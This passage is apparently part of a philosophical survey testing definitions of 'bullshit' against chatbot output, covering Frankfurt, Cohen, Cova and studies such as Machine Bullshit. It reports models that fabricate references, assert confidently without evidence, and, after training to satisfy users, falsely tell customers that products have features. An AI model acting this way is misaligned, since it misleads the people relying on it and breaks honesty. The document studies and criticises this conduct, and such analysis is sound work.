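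The most recent of these replies, Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), argues that the charge against ChatGPT has implausible implications and that earlier critics, including Fisher and Gunkel and Coghlan, did not fully answer it on its own terms. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge's summary for a general audience, gives the examples of people rehearsing a play or singing a song, who are indifferent to the truth of the words but are hardly bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter pursues an ulterior motive without regard for the truth. Routledge thinks that these performers lack such a motive and that chatbots, although they can be biased, lack one too.

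The singer shows that the definition of soft bullshit is too broad, but a small change would exclude her. The definition could cover only statements that someone presents as descriptions of how things are, which were Frankfurt's concern and which singers don't normally make. Requiring an ulterior motive would be a larger change, and it would exclude Pascal, who was only trying to speak colourfully. Neither example helps with the calculator, since we do take its display as a statement of the sum.

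Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north. Similarly, "Juliet" is the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", and it also makes the sentence true. Hicks and colleagues agree that probable sentences are often true, but they don't think this gives a model any concern for truth. Both sides can be right, because a model's output can track the truth without the model having any concern for it.

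If indifference meant failing to track the truth, the random generator would be indifferent, the calculator would not, and a model might be indifferent on some subjects but not others. That result is more useful, but it makes bullshit a matter of reliability, which a standard for procedures already measures. Routledge prefers narrower terms of criticism, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations. Unlike "soft bullshit", a term like that could apply to only some of a model's replies.

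### A missing check

Fisher thinks that language models often do something very like bullshitting, which she calls "mindless bullshitting" and defines without treating the models as speakers. It consists of answering a factual request with something true or false "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". Her definition replaces the speaker's attitude with a test of whether this assessment took place. Because it covers only factual requests, it excludes poems and stories that a user has asked for.

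In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied with a story about an outdoor event in the summer of 1992, with amused onlookers and photographers. In November it answered the same request by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher first thought it had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a note that other users could still get false stories. The second reply was better, but it didn't show whether ChatGPT had checked anything.

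Developers could add a check at several points. A system might compare a draft with online sources and delete or flag anomalies before the user sees it. It might recognise a factual question and pass it to other software, such as Wolfram|Alpha, which can calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates. Or it might retrieve a statement from an outside source instead of composing one. Fisher thinks a model isn't bullshitting when it does any of these things successfully, so her definition allows different verdicts on different replies from the same model. If a model looked up the date when the Berlin Wall opened but made up the five references without checking them, it was bullshitting only about the references.

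The definition is harder to apply to a calculator, which gives an answer and doesn't then check it. Fisher accepts a calculation by Wolfram|Alpha as sufficient, so she would presumably say that calculating is itself a way of assessing the answer. But then we need to know why predicting isn't one too. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its answer depends on what many people have written, which is a kind of evidence. A person who gives the same answer from memory isn't bullshitting. We could say that she assessed the claim when she first learned it, but many people learn capital cities as children without assessing anything.

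Fisher mentions a method in which other language models check whether the content of a draft appears in reference texts. Those models also work by prediction, so if this check counts as an assessment, it must be because of the reference texts, not a different kind of processing.

The random generator falls outside the definition because nobody asks it for facts. If a programmer connected it to a chat window and invited factual questions, it would be bullshitting, even though its sentences would be the same. This result is reasonable for a definition of an activity, and Fisher leaves open whether the sentences themselves are bullshit.

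A more serious difficulty is that the check can be poor. Fisher says that a model can avoid bullshitting even if its output is false and its sources are poor, just as a person isn't bullshitting when she expresses badly supported beliefs. Suppose a model searches for articles on homework, finds a website full of fake references and passes five of them on. For Fisher, it is not mindlessly bullshitting, though this might still be a fault on an account based on careless procedure. She says that a model that assessed all its claims and released only those it judged false might be doing something like lying, but not bullshitting.

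If any check for truth exempts a model from the charge of bullshit, the charge is too easy to escape. A developer could add a check that almost never catches an error, and the model would no longer be bullshitting even though its users were hardly better off. This standard does follow Frankfurt, who thought that liars attend to the truth in their own way.

### Training rewards

Hicks and colleagues suggest that training might give a model the intentions it needs to produce hard bullshit. Developers shape a model through a process rather like selective breeding, giving it the function of imitating human speech. If this function amounts to an intention, they argue, then the model is trying to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, and so to mislead us about what it is doing. Humphries says that it is controversial whether models have intentions, but that if they do, this is in some ways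 worse for them, because they really are trying to deceive us.

The step from imitating to deceiving is doubtful. A chatbot that introduces itself as a program can write like a human without pretending to be one, as a comedian can imitate a politician without trying to fool the audience. If functions count as intentions, a model that developers train to give correct answers has an intention that involves truth, and so does a calculator. By this argument, whether a model is a hard bullshitter depends on what its developers selected for.

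*The Polite Liar* concentrates on this selection and drops the claim about intentions. It discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model is trained to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. According to the paper, people prefer full, polished replies and penalise "I don't know", so this training makes the chatbot sound confident. For example, it might tell a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records.

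The paper concludes that a statement is bullshit when the rewards for impressing an audience, rather than the evidence, determine how firmly it is asserted. In a language model, these rewards take the place of a human bullshitter's intention to impress people, because the model produces the kind of text that impressed people during training.

This substitute gives the right result for the calculator, whose makers wanted correct answers. It works less well for the random generator, whose sentences are the clearest machine-made examples of bullshit. The definition excludes them because nobody trained the program to win approval. It also excludes text from a language model that has had only its initial training on text. Such a model already makes up facts, but no one has yet rewarded it for sounding confident.

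A chatbot could also avoid the charge of bullshit if its rewards depended on truth. *The Polite Liar* holds that the signals in this kind of training, such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, do not encode truth. That claim is too strong for training in general, because developers also use automatic checks of correctness, and human raters sometimes notice errors. Many chatbots are therefore rewarded partly for truth and partly for other qualities, and the paper gives no rule for classifying them. It also reports no new tests, so its examples illustrate the argument but do not show how common the problem is.

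Rewards are also an imperfect guide to what a model has learned. Suppose a newspaper pays reporters according to how many people read their articles. Its reporters may become more accurate if readers avoid those who make mistakes, even though the newspaper isn't rewarding accuracy. Conversely, rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it to guess. If we judge replies only by the rewards behind them, the correct date and the made-up references are both bullshit whenever they come from the same training and its rewards didn't depend on truth.

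*The Polite Liar* proposes another measure that would distinguish them, as a guide for better training:

Φ = expected confidence / expected evidence support

The fraction divides how confidently the reply is worded by how well evidence supports it. A value near 1 means the two match, and a much higher value means the reply sounds surer than the evidence warrants. The date would score near 1 and the invented list far higher, even if the same rewards produced both. According to the paper, measuring the support for a claim remains an open problem.

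The measure is useful because a model can have accurate internal probabilities and still mislead. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, the reader never learns that it was only 70% confident. Φ would detect this fault by comparing the wording with the evidence, without considering the training rewards.

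### A gap between belief and claim

*Machine Bullshit* tries to measure indifference in the trained model directly. Its researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model and treat the probability it gives to a statement's being true as its belief, *p*, which lies between 0 and 1. They also record whether the model tells a user that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). After doing this for many statements, they calculate a "Bullshit Index":

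BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the proportion of statements it claims are true. The number *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it denies the first two and affirms the others, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on his beliefs. If it affirms the first and third and denies the second and fourth, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. The index fits one reading of Frankfurt, in which a bullshitter may have a view but does not let it guide what he says.

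The main experiment used 1,200 imaginary shopping conversations. For part of it, the researchers made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They tested two small Llama models, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, before and after training them to satisfy users. On the original conversations, the index rose by 0.285 after this training. When the product lacked the feature, one of the models claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards.

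These models are old and small and were trained for immediate satisfaction, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the figures. But the figures show that training can make a model's statements to customers depend less on its multiple-choice test answers.

Calling this indifference to truth assumes that the test probability represents what the model takes to be true, and not just which answer usually follows such a question. *Machine Bullshit* uses the term "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality. A sceptic could say, more cautiously, that the model answers one way in a test and another way in a sales conversation. This inconsistency is bad for customers whether or not the model believes anything.

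The index doesn't apply to either of the simpler machines, because the calculator has no probabilities to compare with its display and the random generator has no beliefs to compare with its sentences. A language model can get a low score even if most of its beliefs are false, as long as its claims match them. But the index is calculated from many claims, so it can't classify a single reply. It is also undefined for a model that affirms every statement, because μ₀ is then an average over no statements. For the same reason, it would give no score to a salesman who praised every feature of every product whatever he believed, although he would obviously be a bullshitter.

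Carson's politician would also cause trouble, since her claims follow her beliefs and she still evades the question. *Machine Bullshit* can include speakers like her only because it has a second method, which sorts replies into four forms:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive wording that lacks substance.
- Paltering is the use of selected truths to mislead.
- Weasel words are vague phrases, such as "many experts say", that avoid a definite claim.
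- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence or support.

The researchers had another language model label the replies using written descriptions of these forms. The labels don't depend on the estimated beliefs used in the index. This is true even of paltering, which the paper describes as strategic, because a judge that has only the reply and the facts can detect that the true remarks leave out something important, but not whether the omission was strategic.

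This method suits the sample outputs much better than the index does. The inflated summary and the line about attention are empty rhetoric, as are most sentences from the random generator. The evasive reply is probably paltering, and the invented references are unverified claims. The reply that dates the opening of the Berlin Wall also gives no evidence, so the judge has to treat easily checked common knowledge as support to avoid labelling the date an unverified claim.

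People also find the labels hard to apply. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement between human raters was very low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge agreed with the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but the majority's opinion is a weak standard where the raters were almost evenly divided.

### The attitudes of developers, users and readers

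If a model has no attitudes, a person's attitudes might serve instead. According to *Machine Bullshit*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu define a model's bullshit by the intent of its designers, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. By this standard, a calculator's answers aren't bullshit, because its makers want them to be correct. The random generator's sentences may not be bullshit either, since whoever called it a bullshit generator was presumably joking and had nothing to hide.

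If a language model's developers cared about accuracy, its text might not count as bullshit. But a large company has no single attitude. Its engineers may care about accuracy while its managers care more about how long people use the product.

The user's attitude is more relevant when he passes the text on to someone else. Hicks and colleagues discuss a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. He doesn't care whether it is true, but he wants his teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. He is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, using ChatGPT as a tool. He could also use a calculator to fill the essay with impressive figures he knows nothing about, and nobody would blame the calculator.

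People who ask a language model for a list of five articles or the date the Berlin Wall opened want to know the answer. If the user's attitude decided whether a text is bullshit, the same list would be bullshit when a lazy student copied it into his bibliography but not when an honest student read it.

In *Bullshit activities*, Easwaran (2023) describes cases where one party produces the words and another has the attitude that should go with them. He thinks each kind of speech act has a characteristic intention, and often an attitude that makes it sincere. For example, a warning is meant to make people take care, and it is sincere if the person giving it believes there is a danger. California requires businesses to post warnings about certain chemicals. If a business posts one only to obey the law, without caring whether anyone takes notice, its warning is bullshit. Yet the state may believe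 the chemicals are dangerous, and the sign may help some customers.

A chatbot's correct answer could be similar. Even if the chatbot believes nothing, historians believe that the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. Someone could therefore call the answer bullshit, because the chatbot didn't mean it, and still rely on it, because people who know the facts vouch for it, whereas nobody vouches for the invented references. This would be a promising way to distinguish the two replies, and also the calculator from the random generator. But a model's answer is often hard to trace to anyone in particular, and Easwaran does not offer this test as a definition of bullshit. For him, whether a speech act is bullshit depends on the intentions and attitudes of whoever performs it.

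Easwaran does allow that audiences judge by the intention they can reasonably infer. A specialist may sincerely want her listeners to understand her but use so much jargon that they can't find any meaning in what she says. He thinks she isn't bullshitting, although her listeners could reasonably conclude that she is.

An audience's expectations also affect what it infers. Easwaran remarks that it would feel like bullshit to learn that a loved one had used a chatbot to write an apparently heartfelt letter. But if everyone knew about the practice, we might come to see it as similar to singing a Paul McCartney song to someone we love. Easwaran thinks "Could you pass the salt?" probably changed in this way, from a question whose answer didn't interest the speaker into an ordinary request. People might likewise come to treat chatbots' answers as suggestions to check, and an unchecked list of references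 would then involve less pretence.

One could define bullshit by the audience's inference, so that a text is bullshit if a reasonable reader would infer that its producer didn't mean it or didn't care whether it was true. She wouldn't infer this from a calculator's display or the date the Berlin Wall opened, but she might from the line about attention. The invented references are harder to classify because they look like the work of someone who consulted a catalogue, and she would become suspicious only after searching for the articles. If she knew that a model had produced the list, she might not infer any intention from this reply or any other.

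The definition would give consistent verdicts only if it specified a reader who knows whether the articles exist but ignores what she knows about their source. She would then judge the text by its content and its relation to the facts, as an output-based account requires.

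## Cohen's account of text that cannot be made clear

On Cohen's account, a text is bullshit if nobody could say clearly what it means without changing what it says. A reader judges this from the text alone, by trying to clarify it, so it doesn't matter who or what produced the text.

### Why Cohen gave up his counterexamples

Cohen withdrew the counterexamples to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit that he had taken from academic prose, because they didn't concern the same thing as the definition. Frankfurt was describing an activity, while Cohen was describing a property of texts.

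Cohen still thinks Frankfurt was unwise to write of the "essence" of bullshit after warning that people use the word for almost anything, and that Frankfurt should have offered indifference to truth as the mark of one interesting kind. Frankfurt came to accept much of this. When Cohen called Frankfurt's subject "just one flower in the lush garden of bullshit", Frankfurt joked that he hesitated to agree only because bullshit comes from an animal and not a plant. According to Reitsma, Frankfurt also endorses the suggestion that some bullshit is a product and not an action.

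Cohen argues that a text can be bullshit without any indifference to truth, and that indifference does not always produce bullshit. An honest reader, for example, may believe a passage of bullshit and repeat it. Someone who doesn't care about the truth may also happen to say something true, like a Fourth of July orator who gives the right date for the Declaration of Independence. Cohen says such a remark cannot be bullshit in the sense that interests him.

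The example of the true remark would not persuade Frankfurt, who thinks that bullshit can be true, so it only shows where the two senses differ. Cohen's better evidence is how people argue about the German philosophers Hegel and Heidegger. Critics who call them bullshitters do not usually doubt that they cared about the truth, and the philosophers' defenders reply by explaining what the difficult passages mean. Replying that Hegel was sincere would not help, although it would be a good defence if the charge were indifference to the truth.

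### What "unclarifiable" means

Cohen calls a text unclarifiable if it is obscure and any apparently successful attempt to clarify it produces something we can't recognise as a version of what it said. A badly written tax form is not bullshit of this kind, because an accountant can restate the same rule in plain words.

Cohen lists several ways in which a text can be unclear:

- A sentence may be unclear in itself.
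- A sentence may be clear, while its point in the context is not. Cohen's example is Wittgenstein's remark "If a lion could speak, we would not understand him", which some readers may find clear in meaning but pointless.
- It may be unclear why one statement should make another more believable.

He adds that there are no doubt others. Because of the last two items, a passage could be unclarifiable even if every sentence in it is easy to understand.

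Honest writers can produce text that cannot be made clear without wanting to be obscure. Cohen quotes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's explanation of how this happens to academics who are trying to be profound. They can see that a shallow idea is shallow if they have stated it clearly or can clarify it. They can go on regarding a sentence as profound only if nobody can clarify it, so they tend to produce sentences of that kind. A chatbot could develop the same tendency if the people rating its replies gave high scores to whatever sounded deep.

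### The negation test

Cohen offers a test for unclarity, which he credits to Arthur Brown. A text is unclear if adding or removing the word "not" "makes no difference to its level of plausibility", because someone who would react the same way to a statement and its negation has not grasped any force in the statement. Cohen expects the test to catch the physicist Alan Sokal's spoof article on quantum gravity, which the journal *Social Text* published as serious work in 1996.

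We can apply the test by adding "not" to an ordinary sentence, such as "People notice less of what is around them while they are talking on the phone." Most of us would find it harder to believe that people on the phone do *not* notice less, so the sentence is clear enough for the change to matter.

Negating the line about attention in the sample outputs gives a different result. "Attention is the silence in which form remembers itself" becomes "Attention is not the silence in which form remembers itself", which sounds about as wise. A reader who agreed with the original could also agree with its negation, perhaps adding that attention is more active than silence.

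This shows only that the line is unclear. Cohen introduces the test as a sufficient condition of unclarity, but then makes the stronger claim that it is a sufficient condition of *unclarifiable* unclarity. To support the stronger claim, we also have to try to paraphrase the line. It might mean that we concentrate best when nothing distracts us, or that paying attention to a shape involves recognising it from memory. Both paraphrases are clear, but they are about different things, and nothing in the line favours either. The first omits "form remembers itself", and in the second a person does the remembering instead of the form. If every other attempt fails in a similar way, the line is unclarifiable.

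The test also has a difficulty that Cohen doesn't discuss. The sentence "The number of people who crossed Westminster Bridge last Tuesday was even" is clear, but its negation is exactly as plausible. Burdge, in *Meaning in Gibberish*, complains that "plausible" is itself unclear, and the bridge example shows that it matters how we understand the word. Cohen's reasoning suggests a repair. A reader of the bridge sentence knows that an even total would make it true and an odd total would make its negation true. So we should ask whether she can say what difference the "not" makes, and not only whether she finds one version more likely. The line about attention still fails, because she has no idea what she would be denying.

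The original test will miss some unclear sentences. "Love is the deepest unfolding of being" may seem more plausible than its negation simply because people like to hear good things about love. Cohen allows for such cases by saying the test does not identify all unclarifiable text.

### Poetry and kōans

Good poetry may also be impossible to clarify, and Cohen does not want to call it bullshit. He rejects the obvious solution, that a poem is not offered as a contribution to knowledge, because the same words would then be bullshit or not depending on what the author intended them to be. He wants a sense of "bullshit" that does not depend on intentions.

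The bullshit that concerns Cohen is text that is both unclarifiable and not suggestive. A suggestive text stimulates thought and rewards readers who are willing to accept several interpretations, so it can be valuable even if it cannot be made clear. He thinks this exemption helps to explain how some academics get away with so much, since a few of their unclarifiable remarks really are suggestive and readers then expect the rest to be.

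Burdge tests the exemption on kōans, the very short stories that teachers in Chan, a Chinese Buddhist school, use to help students progress spiritually. In one collection, a student asks what Buddha is, and teachers in different stories answer "the very mind is Buddha", "no mind, no Buddha" and "mind is not Buddha". Nothing in the collection suggests that these answers are incompatible, so Burdge concludes that kōans meet the negation test. He thinks they are valuable bullshit, because the nonsense gradually frees the reader from attachment to language.

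Cohen could reply that kōans are suggestive and therefore not bullshit. Burdge answers that Sokal's article was suggestive too, since it made a point about the nature of philosophical inquiry, but Cohen calls it bullshit. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people learned something from the *hoax* once Sokal had revealed it, and could have learned it from a one-paragraph report without reading the article. A student of a kōan, however, is supposed to benefit from thinking about its words.

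A deeper problem is that whether a text stimulates thought depends on the reader. A meditation teacher might build a good lesson on the line about attention, while a psychology student revising for an exam might get nothing from it. If one inspired reader is enough to exempt a text, almost any string of impressive words could be exempt. Cohen needs to specify how valuable the thoughts must be and how much the text, rather than the reader, must contribute to them, but he does not.

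For chatbots, poetry can be exempted by looking at what the user asked for. The line is at least the right kind of response if she asked for a poem about attention, but not if she asked what attention is. The verdict then depends on the request as well as the words, but not on what the producer intended.

### Clear bullshit

Cohen thinks some text can be made clear and still be bullshit in his sense. All such bullshit lacks an appropriate connection to truth, and being unclarifiable is only one way to lack it. A text can also contain arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or in sensitivity to empirical evidence, which he calls rubbish, or it can be irretrievably speculative. His example of speculation, from the political philosopher David Miller, is the confident remark that people today think about sex far more than their ancestors did a century ago. The remark is clear and contains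 no bad argument, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could find out whether it is true.

The negation test doesn't apply to these defects. For example, we understand what it would mean if people did not think about sex more than they used to.

Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, argue that pseudoscience falls outside both main accounts. Astrologers usually believe in astrology and go to great lengths to prove it, so they aren't indifferent to the truth, and an astrologer's prediction of an earthquake on a particular date is clear. Maes and Schaubroeck suggest starting from Cohen's brief remark about grossly deficient arguments, though they admit the remark is rather vague. The later accounts based on carelessness about evidence develop the same idea, although Moberger's and Johnson's definitions again include the speaker's faults.

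Levy, in *The Weaponization of Bullshit*, finds another exception in Frankfurt's own story about the run-over dog. He thinks the bullshit comes from Wittgenstein, who pretends to forget how figurative language works so that he can show off his concern for accuracy. Yet Wittgenstein's rebuke is perfectly clear. Levy takes such cases as a reminder that nonsensical talk comes in many varieties, and does not propose a new category for them.

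### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt replied to Cohen in 2002, and the twentieth-anniversary edition of *On Bullshit* includes the reply as a postscript. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) summarises Frankfurt's objections. Cohen condemns texts for being unclear but refuses to say what "clear" means, so Frankfurt says he commits the fault he condemns. Cohen also doesn't say how unclear a text must be, or how consistently, before the whole text counts as bullshit. And it is hard to know that a text by its nature cannot be made clear, since an original and complex work may seem absurd until scholars explain it.

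The missing definition is the least serious of these problems. We can recognise bald men without defining baldness, and Cohen's examples and test help readers recognise unclarity. He accepts that people with different background beliefs will apply different standards of clarity, and says that some of them may be wrong. How much unclarity makes a text bullshit matters more for a book than for a single sentence. A chapter with two impenetrable paragraphs and thirty good pages is not obviously bullshit, and Cohen provides no way to decide whether it is. Critics can avoid this problem by saying which paragraphs they mean.

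The worry about future scholars concerns evidence. A single good paraphrase would refute the claim that nobody can clarify a text, so a critic should make that claim only after serious attempts have failed. Frankfurt tried to paraphrase Cohen's main example, Balibar's description of dialectic as a form of explanation "specifically adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle" in the fabric of history. Frankfurt took him to mean that dialectical explanations are especially helpful for showing how class struggle has shaped the course of history.

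This paraphrase is clear and recognisably a version of what Balibar wrote. It also passes the negation test, since a Marxist would certainly object to the claim that such explanations are *not* helpful. So Cohen's paradigm of unclarifiable text can probably be clarified. Cohen could say that the paraphrase is much less impressive than the original, but that is a different complaint, closer to Cova's and Wyatt's accounts of text that contributes less than it appears to.

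### Deliberate obscurity

Critics have also charged that Frankfurt and Cohen both overlook obscurantism, the practice of writing obscurely on purpose to deceive readers. The philosophers Buekens and Boudry describe it as a game of "verbal smoke and mirrors" that suggests depth where there is none. An obscurantist may believe her thesis and fear that nobody will take it seriously in plain words. Frankfurt's definition then excludes her because she is not indifferent to the truth, and Cohen's puts her text in the same class as that of an honest but confused writer.

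Cohen does discuss people who aim at unintelligible text to impress others or to give false support to a claim, and he believes that academic philosophy contains quite a lot of them. He doesn't concentrate on them because critics can't see an author's aims and may accuse an innocent person. The objection that he neglects these writers is more damaging when their obscure text can be clarified. Suppose a consultant writes four dense pages that amount to "sell more and spend less". A patient reader can extract the advice, so the report isn't unclarifiable, but the consultant's clients would have good reason to call it bullshit.

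An account built around the intention to deceive could include the consultant. But it would be process-based and would raise the same questions about a language model's aims as Frankfurt's concealment condition. It would also require readers to distinguish deliberate from accidental obscurity, which they often can't do even with human authors.

### Sentences without an author

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) studied readers' reactions to ten sentences from two websites that combine words at random into grammatical sentences. One website used words from Deepak Chopra's tweets, and the other, the New Age Bullshit Generator, used its programmer's list of profound-sounding words. One of the sentences was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". People chose the vocabulary and the researchers chose the sentences,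 but nobody composed them to say something.

Participants rated how profound each sentence was from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). The researchers told them that the sentences came from "relevant websites" and did not mention that programs had assembled them. In later studies, the researchers added other sentences for comparison, including some of Chopra's real tweets, which they had chosen for their vagueness.

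| Study | Participants | Average for random sentences | Average for other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | none |
| 2 | 187 people online | 2.46 | Chopra's tweets: 2.77 |
| 3 | 114 people online | 2.72 (including Chopra's tweets) | motivational quotations: 3.05; mundane statements: 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 people online | 2.29 | motivational quotations: 3.13 |

People found the random sentences less profound than motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", but far more profound than mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". In the first study, 27% of the students gave the random sentences an average rating above 3, which stood for "fairly profound".

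Students who did worse on a test of reflective reasoning tended to rate the random sentences higher (a correlation of −0.33), as did those with smaller vocabularies (−0.37). In the fourth study, people who gave higher ratings also tended to believe more in the paranormal (0.30), alternative medicine (0.24) and conspiracy theories (0.17). These correlations are modest, and some of them may reflect a general readiness to find things profound, because people who rated the random sentences highly also tended to rate the quotations highly. The researchers therefore measured how much higher each person rated the quotations than the random sentences. In the third study, people who reasoned better showed a larger gap (0.23), but in the fourth the correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant in the full sample.

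Pennycook and colleagues introduced their subject with Frankfurt's definition, but they also said that bullshit implies "but does not contain adequate meaning or truth", which describes a text. They thought that scrambling the words of a bullshit sentence would produce nonsense but not bullshit, because only the grammar suggests that someone is trying to communicate. Levy concludes that they would have done better to cite Cohen.

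Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity*, accepts that random sentences count as Frankfurt's bullshit, because the programs produced them without regard for the truth. This is generous to Frankfurt, whose account also requires concealment, since a program hides nothing. But Wilson mainly argues that the sentences' random origin does not explain why people respond to them as they do. The experiments test whether people find *unclarifiable* statements profound.

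The figures for Chopra's tweets support Cohen. Chopra may well care whether his tweets are true, and the programs certainly didn't, so on Frankfurt's account the two sets of sentences could differ completely. Yet people who rated one set highly very often rated the other highly too (the correlation was 0.88 in the second study). Readers were apparently responding to something the two sets shared, such as vagueness.

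This explains what the experiments measured but doesn't settle what the word "bullshit" means. It also assumes that the sentences can't be made clear. The researchers could have tested this by asking some participants to rate negated versions of the sentences, but they didn't. Wilson suggests a connection with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. If a similar illusion makes the random sentences seem profound, trying to restate one in plain words should make it seem less so.

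Psychologists have continued to use Frankfurt's definition. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, a review of later research, Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues define bullshit as statements made with little or no concern for the truth and call it a type of "false information". If Wilson is right, "false information" does not describe the random sentences, because a sentence must say something definite to be false.

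### Applying the criterion to a chatbot's replies

A chatbot user can apply Cohen's criterion just as a reader of Balibar can, without knowing how the model works or whether it has aims. If she asks the chatbot to explain the line about attention, she can treat its explanation as a proposed paraphrase and compare it with the line, as she would anyone else's. A clear explanation doesn't show that the line can be made clear if its claim is different from the line's.

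The correct answer about the Berlin Wall is clear. The inflated summary is unclear, but it can be made clear, because anyone with the original note can restate "a strategic realignment of the team's temporal commitments" as "Tuesday's meeting is now on Wednesday".

The evasive reply about the job-subsidy policy is harder to classify. All its sentences are clear, but the user may wonder why it mentions a long parliamentary debate. Perhaps the debate delayed the policy until a recession had begun, which would make the policy's effect harder to measure. That would explain the remark, but that claim isn't in the reply. So the reply may have the kind of unclarity that Cohen finds in the remark about the lion, where we understand the sentence but not why anyone would say it in that context.

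The non-existent references are not unclear in any of these ways. Each entry has an author, a journal, a year and page numbers, and the user knows exactly what it would take for the article to exist. The reason for listing the articles is obvious too, since she asked for them. Adding details such as a volume number would only make an entry clearer.

The list doesn't fit Cohen's description of rubbish as grossly insensitive to the evidence, because he applies that description to arguments and the list doesn't argue for anything. If we extend the description to bare claims, we have to say what makes a claim insensitive to evidence and not just false. A wrong departure time read from an old timetable conflicts with the facts as much as an invented article does. They differ in where they came from, but on Cohen's account the origin of a text doesn't affect whether it is bullshit.

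## Cova's and Wyatt's accounts of text that contributes less than it appears to

Cohen's criterion does not cover the non-existent references or the inflated summary. Cova proposes a broader output-based definition, on which bullshit is text that seems to contribute more than it does. Wyatt shortens this definition and applies it to language models.

### Menus and résumés

The comedian Sebastian Marx, who once worked as a waiter in France, makes fun of dish names such as "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which means fish and potatoes. Cova adds a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib, in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil.

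Cova calls such names truth-tracking bullshit because they fit the food. Nobody would describe venison as a fisherman's hodgepodge, and an experienced diner can guess roughly what the dish will be. Flattering résumés work the same way, making claims that are not strictly false. Someone who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" in a professor's laboratory. Another person, who made a speech in the street outside the United Nations building, writes that he presented his work in front of the UN.

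These examples are harder for process-based accounts than Carson's politician, who avoids her question. The writer of a menu answers the question of what there is to eat, so he is not indifferent to inquiry in Stokke and Fallis's sense. He is not indifferent to truth either, since false descriptions would bring complaints. He may also have been careful about evidence, asking the chef what was in each dish and having the staff check the list.

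Cova argues that the writer's wish to mislead diners about the quality of the food makes no difference to whether the names are bullshit. We can test this claim by imagining a trainee who has read only menus like this one and sincerely believes that this is how to describe fish. He doesn't want to mislead anyone, but a diner who gets the sardines would call his menu bullshit as readily as any other.

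### Cova's definition

By Cova's definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

- someone presents it as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or it appears at first sight to be one; and
- a minimally competent inquirer who inspected it more closely would find that it makes a much less interesting contribution.

For Cova, an interesting contribution answers a question that matters to us, and does so in a surprising or illuminating way. It might give us unexpected information or help us connect things we already knew. Cova admits that he relies partly on an intuitive understanding of "interesting", because whether something is interesting depends on how people respond to it.

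A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms in the claim and the basics of any theory behind it, can spot obvious fallacies, and knows what most people in her community know, but she need not be a specialist. What most people know changes, so the claim that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system can be bullshit in Europe today even though it was not in the fifteenth century.

Text can be bullshit even if its actual reader is not competent enough to detect it. Cova quotes two sentences about heat from a psychological test that mixes real physics with imitations, and admits that he could not tell which was real. Someone who had studied basic thermodynamics could tell, and that is enough to make the imitation bullshit.

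Closer inspection involves asking what the claim really means, then looking up easily accessible information to see whether the claim is trivial and whether it is true or at least reasonably supported. Cova limits inspection to these basic checks so that not every failed idea counts as bullshit. If a scientist proposes a bold but plausible hypothesis and a colleague disproves it after years of work, the scientist wasn't talking bullshit, because no basic check would have exposed the error.

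A claim can fail inspection because it is meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence or irrelevant to the discussion. Cova's definition therefore covers most of the examples that led others to propose rival definitions. For example, the politician's remarks about the Supreme Court are irrelevant to her question, and the claim that homeopathy cures cancer is false. The definition also covers what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "deepities", sentences that are true but trivial on one reading and striking but obviously false on another.

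The word "interesting" also means that only some lies count as bullshit. A husband hiding an affair says he had lunch with Bob from accounting. Cova does not count this as bullshit, because the husband deliberately chose something dull. If he had claimed he had lunch with Barack Obama, his lie would also have been bullshit.

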